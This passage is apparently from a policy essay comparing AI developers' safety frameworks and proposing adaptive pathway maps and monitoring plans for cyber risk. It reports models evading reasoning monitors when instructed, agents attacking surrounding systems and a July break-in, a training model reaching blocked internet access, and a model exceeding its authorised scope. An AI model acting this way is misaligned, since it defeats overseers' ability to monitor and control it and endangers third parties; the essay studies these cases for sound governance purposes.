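In version 3.4 Anthropic still gives one list of planned measures for each threshold. For new chemical or biological weapons, for example, it plans both to extend its protections and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early, so these are not alternatives. Since Anthropic has also dropped most of its promise to pause, a reader can't tell what it would do if the listed measures failed. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments do not cover.

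OpenAI gives itself more options, at least at High, the lower of its two thresholds. To show that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with a model, OpenAI can argue that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It lists five other arguments to address the danger that a model causes harm on its own, including that the model lacks the ability and that its permissions are restricted. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions of release.

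This is close to a transfer station, because OpenAI has several ways to meet one standard. But it has not said when it would use each one, and it calls its detailed examples illustrative. Soon after the framework came out, the newsletter ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised its clearer structure but complained that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance. OpenAI does promise to set a pass mark for each safeguard, but only when it plans a particular release.

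At the Critical threshold, OpenAI no longer has a choice and must halt until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified them when it published the framework in April 2025.

Google leaves the most to be decided later, since it may choose specific measures only after a model crosses a threshold. In a passage Karnofsky quotes from its first framework, published in 2024, Google said that if a model reached a warning mark before the safeguards were ready, it would either put further work on hold or introduce additional protocols, such as more precise tests. Better tests are a sensible response to a warning that may be false, but they are also tempting because a developer can keep testing until it gets the answer it wants.

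### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI first had to use the Critical part of its framework in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of strong test results.

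It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, with systems that read the model's reasoning and could trigger a review and interrupt risky activity.

Whether a partial pause satisfied the framework depends on how one reads the framework. The halt arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and the framework requires extra safeguards, but not a halt, for a model that OpenAI only forecasts will reach that level. One could also say that OpenAI specified the missing safeguards when it set out stricter requirements on 7 August, and so had already met the condition for lifting the halt. On this second reading, the condition is weak,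 because a developer can specify a safeguard in an afternoon and need months to build it. A separate rule in the framework closes part of this gap by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that a significant share of the work was still on hold as of 18 August. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research into the new environments first, which was sensible because that research could show whether the other work was safe to resume.

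On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and, in the same announcement, judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning, but limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It planned to extend those functions later to people doing defensive work.

The table separates what OpenAI had written down in April 2025 from what it worked out in the summer of 2026.

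| Step | In the April 2025 framework | Worked out in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards | Pause only the work that falls short of new security requirements |
| Monitor | Oversight of the model is one possible safeguard | Monitor all use of Astra with tools |
| Resume | Safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Move safety and alignment work first |
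| Release | Safeguards must be sufficient, and trusted access is one option | Give advanced cyber functions to selected testers first |

OpenAI had thus foreseen most of the types of response, but not the combination it would need for a Critical model. It knew about this gap, and wrote in the April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The update was still unfinished on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

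Working out the response late did not necessarily make it a bad one. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. In another OpenAI test, based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did.

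These are the company's own figures, and the published framework sets no minimum score for them. Astra refused far more often than its predecessor, but an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI would have withheld the model at a refusal rate of 85 percent. OpenAI also has filters and monitoring to catch requests that the model fails to refuse, so the refusal rate understates the overall protection.

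OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, also contained a warning about the monitoring itself. It reported that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found Astra better behaved overall, so this didn't show that the model would try to evade monitoring unprompted. But OpenAI was relying more on monitoring just as its models were becoming harder to monitor. A flood planner who saw a measure weakening in this way would prepare its replacement, and OpenAI did say that it needed ways to check models beyond reading their reasoning.

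Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also slow or stop harmless work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task running through the programming interface would end. Monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

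### What set off the pauses

OpenAI stopped or held back work at least six times that summer and autumn, and Astra's threshold was only one of the reasons.

| What OpenAI stopped or held back | When | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the July break-in | Incident |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models for release | Two weeks, before 18 August | Mainly the incident |
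| Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | From 7 August | Capability threshold |
| The largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Incident and capability threshold |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days, after 20 September | Incident |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Autumn 2026 | Failed alignment test |

The causes of the two-week pause are partly a matter of interpretation. The pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In its August post, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In September, it described the pause as following the break-in, which did not involve Astra. The largest run stayed on hold longer while the company raised its standards for training environments and gathered more evidence about how its models behaved.

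The September pause had a simpler cause. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access that OpenAI had tried to block. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

In November, OpenAI cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it had held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, had reported in September that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Critical threshold alone cannot explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra at that level.

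Only one of the six decisions, the partial pause of 7 August, followed from a capability threshold alone. The framework did cover the shelved release reasonably well. OpenAI lists following instructions as one way to show that a model will not cause harm on its own, and a model that fails a test of this may not have sufficient safeguards for release. But when there is evidence that existing safeguards are not working, the framework commits OpenAI only to checking that evidence and reviewing the safeguards. It does not mention pausing training after an incident, which OpenAI did in July and again in September.

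The town behind the sea dike would have the same problem if its plan depended only on the harbour gauge. Poor maintenance or a design mistake can make a dike leak when the sea is well below the trigger, so the town needs a plan for leaks as well as for a rising sea. An AI developer similarly needs a trigger for incidents, with responses that depend on how serious the failure is.

OpenAI has since built something like this on a small scale. Under its new monitoring rules, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue.

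Being able to stop quickly also makes false alarms less disruptive. IT之家 reports that a system called the Control Room can stop further output from research work within 35 seconds of an order. A team that can halt one activity in seconds and restart it the same day has less reason to hesitate than a company deciding whether to suspend all its training.

At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Training would stop unless the developer could justify continuing. OpenAI admits that nobody can yet make these arguments as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft or nuclear plants,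 so the rule's effect would depend heavily on how strict the reviewers were.

### One fixed response or a choice of several

The main argument for a single response is that it is easier to enforce. If a commitment requires one set of safeguards or a halt, an outsider only has to check whether the safeguards are in place and, if not, whether the developer has stopped. If the developer may choose among several responses, the outsider also has to judge whether it chose well. A developer in a hurry has an obvious reason to choose the one that slows it down least. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", as long as they still reduce the risk.

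A promise to halt can also have effects beyond the company. GovAI argued that Anthropic's old promise made releasing a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to its reputation. Pausing would have shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious, which might have prompted others to act. Restricting a few functions would attract less attention.

Supporters of preparing several responses reply that a developer whose only option is to halt will look for ways not to. It may avoid declaring that a model has reached the threshold, a risk that GovAI reports was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy. Or it may rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. GovAI had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and concluded that it was better for the company to be honest about this than to retain a promise it would not fulfil.

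Anthropic's change is weaker evidence for preparing several responses than it first appears. The company was mainly concerned about falling behind less careful rivals, and a longer list of safeguards would not have removed that concern unless one of them let it keep up. The list needs at least one response that sets a developer back less than stopping would and still reduces the risk enough.

When the danger is misuse, a developer often has an alternative to stopping. It can withhold the dangerous functions from most users, as OpenAI did with Astra. But restricting users does not prevent someone from stealing the model's weights, because a thief does not need an account. GovAI reports Karnofsky's claim that the highest standard of security is not currently possible. If a model needed that standard, the developer would have no adequate alternative to stopping, however many responses it had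 prepared.

OpenAI's pauses also show that a leading developer will sometimes stop, even at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". But they were short, and each had a fairly clear purpose, such as repairing the isolation of its training systems. Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause of unknown length, until someone invented a new safeguard. A promise to stop for repairs is easier to keep than a promise to stop indefinitely, so a drafter who wants a halt to be credible should state what would end it.

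Every route on a DAPP map meets the same minimum standard, so choosing the cheapest is usually good planning. This only partly answers the worry about the cheapest choice, which is much stronger for AI because the developer itself often tests whether a safeguard meets the standard. If a developer estimates the effects of four safeguards and is too optimistic about one, it is particularly likely to choose that one, because the mistake makes a cheap measure look adequate. More options give it more chances to make such a mistake.

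### Writing the conditions in advance

A developer can keep several responses available and still limit its own discretion by writing down beforehand when it may use each one. Anthropic already has one rule of this kind, but that rule depends on competitors' position rather than on how well the safeguards work. The table below uses invented figures to show what conditions based on safeguards might look like for a cybersecurity threshold.

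| What the tests show | Response |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests succeed, and the model stays within its authorised scope | General release |
| More dangerous requests succeed, but the model stays within its scope | Release to vetted users only |
| The model sometimes goes beyond its scope | No release, and further training only in isolated, monitored environments |
| Isolation or monitoring has failed, or the tests are inconclusive | Halt until an independent reviewer confirms the repair or the results |

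The developer would start at the bottom row and move up only when it had the evidence. Halting is then the default, but not the only option. This also partly addresses the enforcement problem, because an outsider can compare the test results with the conditions instead of having to reassess the whole decision.

In 2026, the third row would have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release if the press account is right, and the fourth would have required a halt after the September incident. GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. The model itself failed to refuse 8.5 percent of the requests in OpenAI's tests. Before a general release, OpenAI would have had to show that its filters and monitoring stopped nearly all of those requests. Without that evidence, only vetted users would have had access. This might have been too strict, but critics and the company could at least have argued about a number.

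The developer also has to prepare the responses before it needs them. It cannot limit a model to vetted users if it has no way of vetting them, and an independent reviewer who first hears of the model during a crisis will take weeks to understand it. Preparing four responses costs more than preparing one, and the developer may never use some of them. It can save money by fully preparing only those with long lead times, as a town might reserve land for a barrier without designing the gates.

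No table will cover every case. Over the summer, OpenAI had a break-in by its own agents, which a drafter in April 2025 might not have thought to include. An unforeseen case should therefore default to the strictest response until the developer has written a suitable condition. The developer should also be able to tighten the conditions at any time, but loosen them only for future models. Otherwise it could rewrite the table as soon as a model failed to qualify for release, and the commitment would be no harder to escape than a simple promise to halt.

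## Drawing the pathway map

A table of conditions shows a developer which response to use when a test result comes in. Planners add a pathway map to show how long that response will last, what should replace it, and when to start preparing the replacement.

Nobody seems to have published such a map for an AI risk. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, come closest. They list what a government might have to do in an AI crisis, such as containing a model already in use, and rate each item against a range of scenarios. The resulting grid does not order the items in time, and they note that it does not specify triggers. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that public bodies combine capability monitoring with risk tiers and conditional controls. *Lessons from complexity theory for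 AI governance* (2025) recommends borrowing adaptive management from climate policy, and points out that prominent AI governance frameworks do not specify what information should lead to changing them.

A worked example for one risk, help with cyberattacks, shows what a map could add. The developer, capability levels, lead times and costs are all invented. Only the types of response come from published frameworks.

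### The axis and the responses

A map needs one main objective. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) looks for threats with a substantial likelihood of doing more than $10 billion of damage. The invented developer turns this into a limit and aims to keep the chance that its models contribute to such an attack below 1 percent a year.

The horizontal axis shows capability, from level 0 to level 10. At level 0, the developer's best model succeeds about half the time at a hacking task that takes an expert one hour. The length of the task doubles with each level, so it is 16 hours at level 4 and about three working weeks at level 7.

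Two of Karnofsky's tripwires help define these levels. Suppose that at level 4 a model could dramatically improve the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources, and that at level 7 it could dramatically speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws. Karnofsky calls current attempts to place tripwires educated guesses, and the placements here are cruder than those.

The axis has two time scales beneath it, like those for the two climate scenarios on the IJsselmeer map. The developer's models gain a level every three months if progress is fast, close to the pace METR measured for software tasks since 2024, and every six months if it is slow, which is nearer the longer-term trend.

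| Response | Enough until level | If progress is fast | If progress is slow | Lead time | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 2 | Month 6 | Month 12 | In place | None extra |
| Monitoring of use | 4 | Month 12 | Month 24 | 3 months | $2 million |
| Vetted access | 7 | Month 21 | Month 42 | 6 months | $5 million |
| Internal use only | 9 | Month 27 | Month 54 | 1 month | $15 million |
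| Halted training | No limit | n/a | n/a | Days | $25 million |
| Stronger weight security | 9 | Month 27 | Month 54 | 12 months | $3 million on top |

The lead times include time for testing and decisions, and the costs include lost sales. Vetted access includes monitoring, because a vetted user can still be dishonest or have an account stolen. Under the internal-use-only option, the developer loses sales of newer models but keeps selling its older ones.

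Each response has a limit for a different reason. Users can get around refusals with jailbreaks. Attackers can get past monitoring by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests from many accounts. At level 7, a single misused account could do too much damage for vetting to be enough. Even internal use has a limit, since a model can attack outsiders from inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

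The last two rows, stronger weight security and halting training, work differently from the others. Ordinary security is enough until level 4, when a state would have good reason to steal the model and the developer needs stronger security alongside its other responses. Halting training stops the developer from moving further along the axis, so the response in force at that level remains adequate, at least for a while. A developer that halts at level 3 can keep selling its model with monitoring, but one that halts at level 8 must keep its newest model in-house.

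### Removing sequences and marking transfers

The first four responses form a ladder with six possible upward moves. The developer leaves out one of them, the move from refusal training straight to internal use, because it is too drastic at level 2, when two milder measures would do. Haasnoot and colleagues drew such rejected sequences faintly in the background of the IJsselmeer map, which is good practice because it lets readers dispute the choice.

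The map also omits moves back down the ladder. If monitoring is no longer enough at level 4, the developer cannot return to it at level 5. Better filters could extend the monitoring line, but the developer should then redraw the map and explain what changed.

| At level | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Refusal training | Monitoring or vetted access |
| 4 | Monitoring | Vetted access or internal use only |
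| 7 | Vetted access | Internal use only |
| 9 | Internal use only | Halted training |
| Any | Any response | Halted training |

The map shows levels 0 to 10 along the bottom, with two time scales underneath: months 0 to 30 for fast progress and 0 to 60 for slow progress. A horizontal line for refusal training runs just above the axis and ends at level 2 with a short vertical bar, which marks a tipping point. Above it, the line for monitoring runs to level 4, vetted access to level 7 and internal use to level 9. This order puts the lines that end early closest to the current policy, as on the IJsselmeer map. A circle marks each transfer in the table, and vertical lines join the circles.

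Weight security goes in a separate strip along the top, with ordinary security changing to stronger security at level 4. No route may pass level 4 until the stronger security is working. A stop sign marks halted training, and the developer can place it anywhere on a route but must place it by level 9. Planners who would rather not draw by hand can use the Pathways Generator. *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation* (Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues, 2024) lists this software tool among the aids for designing pathways with experts and stakeholders.

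### Three pathways compared

Many routes remain because the developer can stop anywhere. The scorecard compares three. *Step by step* suits someone who wants to keep models widely available for as long as the objective allows. *Early vetting* suits someone who distrusts filters. *Early stop* suits someone who thinks developers should not build models that a state would want to steal.

| | Step by step | Early vetting | Early stop |
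|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Monitoring | Vetted access | Monitoring |
| Level 4 | Vetted access | Vetted access | Halt |
| Level 7 | Internal use only | Internal use only | n/a |
| Level 9 | Halt | Halt | n/a |
| Cost over 30 months, fast progress | $312 million | $330 million | $462 million |
| Cost over 30 months, slow progress | $144 million | $180 million | $174 million |
| Access for defenders | Open until level 4, then vetted until level 7 | Vetted from level 2 to level 7 | Open, but only to models below level 4 |
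| Main weakness | Filters may fail before level 4 | Vetting may exclude useful defenders | Rivals may continue |

The costs come from the first table. If progress is fast, for example, the step-by-step developer pays for six months of monitoring ($12 million), nine months of vetted access ($45 million), six months of internal use ($90 million) and three months of halted training ($75 million). It also pays $90 million for 30 months of work on weight security, which it starts immediately.

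Early vetting costs $18 million more than step by step if progress is fast and $36 million more if it is slow, but the developer does not have to rely on filters alone between levels 2 and 4. Someone who expects users to get past the filters early may think this is worth the extra money.

Early stop is by far the most expensive pathway if progress is fast, because the developer gives up 18 months of further development instead of three. If progress is slow, it costs slightly less than early vetting. The ranking also depends on the assumed cost of halting. With fast progress, early stop would be cheaper than step by step only if halting cost less than $15 million a month. That is the assumed cost of internal use, and halting should cost more because the developer also loses the new models' help with its own work. With slow progress, early stop would be cheaper than step by step if halting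 cost less than $20 million a month.

These are the developer's own costs. The scorecard omits what the public gains from more capable models and what the public loses from the risk that remains even when the developer meets its objective. A regulator using the same map would want to add both to the scorecard.

### Choices that close off others

So far the developer has kept the model's weights private. If it publishes them, anyone can download the model and remove its refusal training. The developer can then no longer monitor the model's use, vet its users or withdraw it. The developer can still halt training of the next model, but that does nothing about the copies already in circulation.

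On the map, publishing the model's weights is a line that leaves the current policy and has no transfer stations. It has to end earlier than the line for refusal training, because the model must be acceptably safe without any safeguards. Suppose the model meets that condition up to level 1. Other people can improve a published model with better tools or further training. If they raised a model released at level 0.5 by one level, it would pass its tipping point and the developer would have no response left. Before publishing, the developer should therefore estimate how capable others could make the model.

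This problem is easy to miss in a list of commitments. The list may require monitoring at level 2 and vetted access at level 4, with no note that publishing a model at level 0 makes both impossible for that model. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more generally that early interventions can lock a system into a course that is hard to correct with later regulation.

Publishing weights may still be the right choice for some models. Defenders can run a published model on systems they cannot connect to the internet, and outside researchers can study it more closely. If an equally capable model is already public, another adds less risk. But these benefits have to justify giving up every later response, whereas a developer that offers access through its own servers can still change its mind.

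Theft rules out the same responses, which is one reason to start on security early. Ordinary business decisions can also make responses harder to use. If the developer signs three-year contracts that promise customers every new function, it may have to break them to introduce vetted access at level 4. It can avoid this by adding a clause now that lets it restrict dangerous functions, much as the Dutch could limit building along the IJsselmeer shore.

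### Work that has to start now

The map also gives the latest date for starting each piece of work. Each date below is the date when the developer needs the response, minus the lead time.

| Work | Latest start if progress is fast | Latest start if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Month 3 | Month 9 |
| Vetted access after a period of monitoring | Month 6 | Month 18 |
| Vetted access from level 2 | Now | Month 6 |
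| Stronger weight security | Now | Month 12 |

Weight security is the most urgent item for a developer going step by step, although it isn't needed until level 4. A developer working from a list ordered by capability would probably reach it after monitoring. If the developer waits three months to see how fast its models improve, it saves $9 million on security but risks a three-month halt at level 4.

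Starting today may not be enough either. If the security work took 15 months instead of 12, fast progress would still force a three-month halt. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns more generally that many preparations may not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

Governments have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of the 65 government capabilities on their list, and all but one usually needed preparation before a crisis. Cyberattacks were among the easier cases, because existing institutions could deploy several of the capabilities at short notice. These are pilot results, and at most two people rated each capability.

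### First steps that people can share

Supporters of the three pathways disagree about where the developer should end up, but they can agree on much of what it should do this month. All three pathways need monitoring, since early vetting includes it and early stop relies on it from level 2. Two also need stronger weight security. Early stop doesn't need it if the developer measures capability accurately and halts in time, but its supporters might accept it as a precaution against mistakes. The developer can therefore start work on monitoring and weight security without choosing a pathway.

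The first real disagreement comes at level 2, where the developer must choose between open and vetted access. To keep vetted access possible, it has to start work on vetting now, because the work takes six months and level 2 could arrive that soon. It can save money by building only the slow parts now, such as a way to verify identities, and leaving the rules on who qualifies until later.

Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked government capabilities under several decision rules. One rule favoured capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, and another favoured those with no substitute. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright, under which mobilising institutions qualified in just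 4 percent of scenarios. If a larger study confirms the pattern, governments could start building both capabilities before agreeing on how much risk to accept.

However, agreement on a first step can hide a bias. Some researchers think that maps built from tipping points favour small changes. A critic of AI development could object that a map beginning with refusal training already assumes the developer should continue development. In their 2024 review, Haasnoot and colleagues reply that planners can discover that larger changes are needed by testing a plan against more extreme conditions. They also describe *backcasting*, in which planners start from the future they want and work backwards. The critic could start from a world in which nobody trains a model above level 4 and ask what would have to happen first. The answer would probably include agreements with rivals, which are missing from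 a map of one developer's safeguards.

### Objections to the map

The most obvious objection is that the capability levels are guesses. Haasnoot and colleagues were also guessing to some extent when they drew the IJsselmeer map. They had no model results for the measures that reduce demand for water, so they worked with the regional water boards to express each measure as an amount of lake water. They thought the timing only had to be roughly right.

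A developer can test whether its guesses about the tipping points are good enough by moving them all and seeing whether its first steps change. If every response failed one level earlier than assumed and progress were fast, work on monitoring would have to start now instead of in month 3, and the security work would finish three months late. If every response lasted one level longer, the security work could wait until month 3. In either case the developer should start both soon, so an error of one level does little harm to the immediate plan. It would be much worse if the responses failed two levels early, because refusal training would already be inadequate.

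But roughly right timing is harder to defend for AI. The water boards had managed water for a long time, and everyone could measure the lake in centimetres. Nobody has much experience of vetting users for a model at level 7. Dutch planners who find that a measure will fail ten years early may still have decades to respond, whereas a developer that is wrong by one level loses three months. Haasnoot and colleagues considered computer modelling crucial for estimating the dates better. An AI developer would need to model how attackers, defenders and safeguards affect one another, and such a model is harder to check against past data.

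The tipping points may also move because people respond to the technology. Karnofsky gives the example of fraud, where early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection before the damage becomes too great. If defenders use AI to repair software faster than attackers can exploit it, vetted access might last beyond level 7. If attackers share a reliable way past the filters, monitoring might fail at level 3. The developer should therefore check the safeguards as well as the model's capability.

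A second difficulty is that cyber capability cannot be measured on a single scale. OpenAI's canary tests cover three skills, and a model could be much better at finding flaws than at carrying out a whole attack. The developer could place each model according to its strongest skill, which is cautious but may restrict a model that cannot complete an attack. Using the weakest skill might miss a model that supplies the one skill a human team lacks. If the threat is a state that already has capable hackers, the strongest skill is probably the better guide.

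Developers may also be unable to measure the right-hand side of the axis. Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. If a model does well on them, developers have no practical way left to show that it lacks the dangerous capability, and he thinks they should then assume a strong possibility that the model has it. If a developer's hardest test stops at level 7, the developer cannot tell a model at level 7 from one at level 9, so it would have to halt at level 7 or develop a harder test before going further.

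Responses to one risk can also affect another. Monitoring for cyberattacks may help a developer detect people seeking biological weapons. Restricting a model to internal use keeps it from criminals but gives one company sole use of a powerful tool. Power concentration is one of the four dangers that Mengesha and colleagues examine. On the IJsselmeer, raising the lake would help with floods and droughts but could destroy shallow water that wildlife needs. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested building shallow zones and islands to compensate for that loss. An AI developer could likewise let independent researchers use a model that it withholds from the public.

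Drawing all these effects on one map would make it unreadable. The 2024 review lists multiple actors and hazards among the method's continuing difficulties, and describes *nested* maps, which pair a simple overview with a detailed map. A developer could draw one map for each risk and use the overview to mark responses that appear on several maps. Halted training would appear on all of them, so training would stop as soon as any one risk reached its last tipping point.

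A neat diagram with numbered levels can make a guess look like a measurement. The scorecard has the same problem, since its $312 million looks like an audited figure. Climate planners often use looser maps when they have few numbers. Haasnoot and colleagues found that 61 percent of the pathway figures they reviewed were metro maps, but some of these had no exact thresholds and showed only reasons to adapt further, or short-, medium- and long-term options.

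A developer could start with that kind of map, which might show monitoring as the next step "if users regularly get past refusals" without giving a level. The developer would need levels later to work out whether the security work can finish in time. It should then draw each tipping point as a range and print the reason for the range beside the line. That would let an outside expert who thinks vetted access will fail at level 5 instead of level 7 object before the developer relies on it.

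## Writing the monitoring plan

A pathway map shows a developer what to do at each level of capability, but someone still has to check which level its models have reached and whether the tipping points are in the right place. A *monitoring plan* sets out what to measure, how often, who measures it and who must act on the result. Frontier safety frameworks already contain a good deal of monitoring, but they are weaker on what happens outside the model and on what to do when a test stops working.

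### The Dutch Signal Group

In the Dutch Delta Programme, a Signal Group of ten experts from research institutes watches for reasons to change the plan. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) describes how the group chose what to track. A separate group checks whether people did the planned work and whether it helped. An AI developer needs both kinds of monitoring, because a developer that confirms it installed every filter it promised still doesn't know when it will need better ones.

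The experts first listed the plan's main decisions and the assumptions behind them. One assumption was that the Rhine can bring at most 18,000 cubic metres of water a second into the country, because at higher flows it floods in Germany first. Then they asked which developments could bring a decision forward or make an assumption false, and which measurements would reveal each development early and reliably enough. The table shows some of the signposts they chose.

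| Main signpost | Why it matters | Supporting signpost | Who tracks the main signpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level expected on the Dutch coast | The plan's scenarios assume a range | Measured global sea level, which is less noisy | Signal Group |
| How often the storm surge barriers close | Shows the effect of higher seas and storms | Alarms for closing, which are more frequent | Regional programmes |
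| Winter days when the IJsselmeer cannot drain | Affects the plan for the lake | None | IJsselmeer programme |
| Shortage of rain in dry periods | Affects the supply of fresh water | Number of farm sprinklers, which shows how farmers respond | Signal Group with others |

Measurements close to the cause, such as global sea level, tend to give earlier warnings, while those close to the harm, such as flood damage, are more likely to persuade officials to fund action. Haasnoot and colleagues therefore recommend using both.

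They also suggest grading signals by the probability that chance alone would produce the observed trend. A signal would be strong if that probability is below 5 percent, moderate at 5 to 15 percent, and weak at 15 to 25 percent. A weak signal may justify research or preparation, but building a new barrier would usually require a strong one. If a measure takes decades to build and being late would be disastrous, planners may have to decide before any signal appears.

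The Signal Group advises, and government bodies at several levels decide. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it essential to settle which body is responsible for which decision. Some of the people they consulted saw little need for the group because the programme already used scenarios and updated its plans every six years.

In 2018 it was too early to tell whether the system worked. The group had warned early that sea level rise might accelerate, and the programme responded with more research. That was sensible for a weak signal, but the system will face a harder test when a signal requires expensive action. The programme had also set no numerical trigger values and treated a detected trend as enough. AI developers that publish test scores for their thresholds are more exact.

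### Choosing what to measure

Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, propose four criteria. Two apply to each signpost. *Relevance* is how closely the quantity behind the signpost follows the uncertainty that could make the plan fail. *Observability* is how well the readings reveal that quantity. It requires accuracy, meaning little consistent error in one direction, and precision, meaning little random variation. Together they determine how useful a signpost is:

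informativeness = relevance × observability.

A biology quiz may be easy to score but have little to do with making a weapon. The ideal trial, in which novices try to make a weapon, would be highly relevant, but nobody can run it.

The other two criteria apply to the whole system. It is *complete* if it tracks every uncertainty that could make the plan fail, and *parsimonious* if it does so with as few signposts as possible. One signpost can cover two uncertainties if both call for the same response. A town that would raise its levees whether the cause was heavier rain or new land use can just measure the river. A second signpost that always moves with the first adds little, and their agreement can give planners false confidence. A developer that runs five similar quizzes and gets the same answer from each learns little more than it would from one.

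Raso and colleagues tried the criteria on the Niger River at Niamey, Niger's capital. They imagined that planners had adopted an adaptive plan in 1985, when levees protected the city up to a flow of 2,000 cubic metres a second. The planners would raise the levees if floods became more frequent than once in 25 years. The researchers used a statistical model of the yearly peak flow to compare two signposts.

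| | Average yearly peak over 15 years | Highest peak in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a rise in typical floods | Yes | Yes |
| Detects more variation between years | Hardly | Yes |
| Random variation | Lower | Higher |
| In the records to 2013 | Rose from 1997, passed its highest trigger value in 2012 | Rose from 2010, clearly passed its trigger in 2012 |

In theory, the highest peak was enough by itself, because it covered both kinds of change. But in the records, the average began to rise 13 years earlier. Raso and colleagues treat the average as an early warning and the highest peak as confirmation. A planner who dropped the average to simplify the plan would have lost that warning. Even together, the two signposts gave no clear-cut signal, and some risk remained of acting needlessly or too late.

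Raso, Kwakkel and Timmermans (2019), in *Assessing the capacity of adaptive policy pathways to adapt on time*, ran a similar test on the Afsluitdijk, the dam between the IJsselmeer and the sea. The average rate of sea level rise was an excellent signpost for faster rise but almost useless for detecting stronger storms, which could also make the dam unsafe. The yearly maximum water level, averaged over 20 years, detected both.

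Capability tests have the same weakness as the sea level signpost. They may accurately show that a model has improved, but not that attackers have become more numerous or better at using it.

The yearly maximum could show that the dam needed strengthening, but it could not reliably show that the risk had fallen far enough to make part of the dam smaller. The researchers needed data from four more measuring stations to improve the signal for reduced risk. A developer should similarly expect to need better evidence to remove a safeguard than to add one.

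### How often Anthropic tests

Anthropic logs the changes to its policy, so readers can follow how its testing interval has changed.

| Policy | When Anthropic must make a full assessment |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | After a fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months |
| October 2024 | After a fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of improvements made after training |
| July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable or riskier models |

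*Effective compute* combines the amount of computation with gains in efficiency. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. An interval based on this measure gets shorter in calendar time when a developer scales up faster. But developers can also improve a finished model with better tools or further training, so the policy added a limit in months.

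Under its current policy, Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The rule on internal use matters because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

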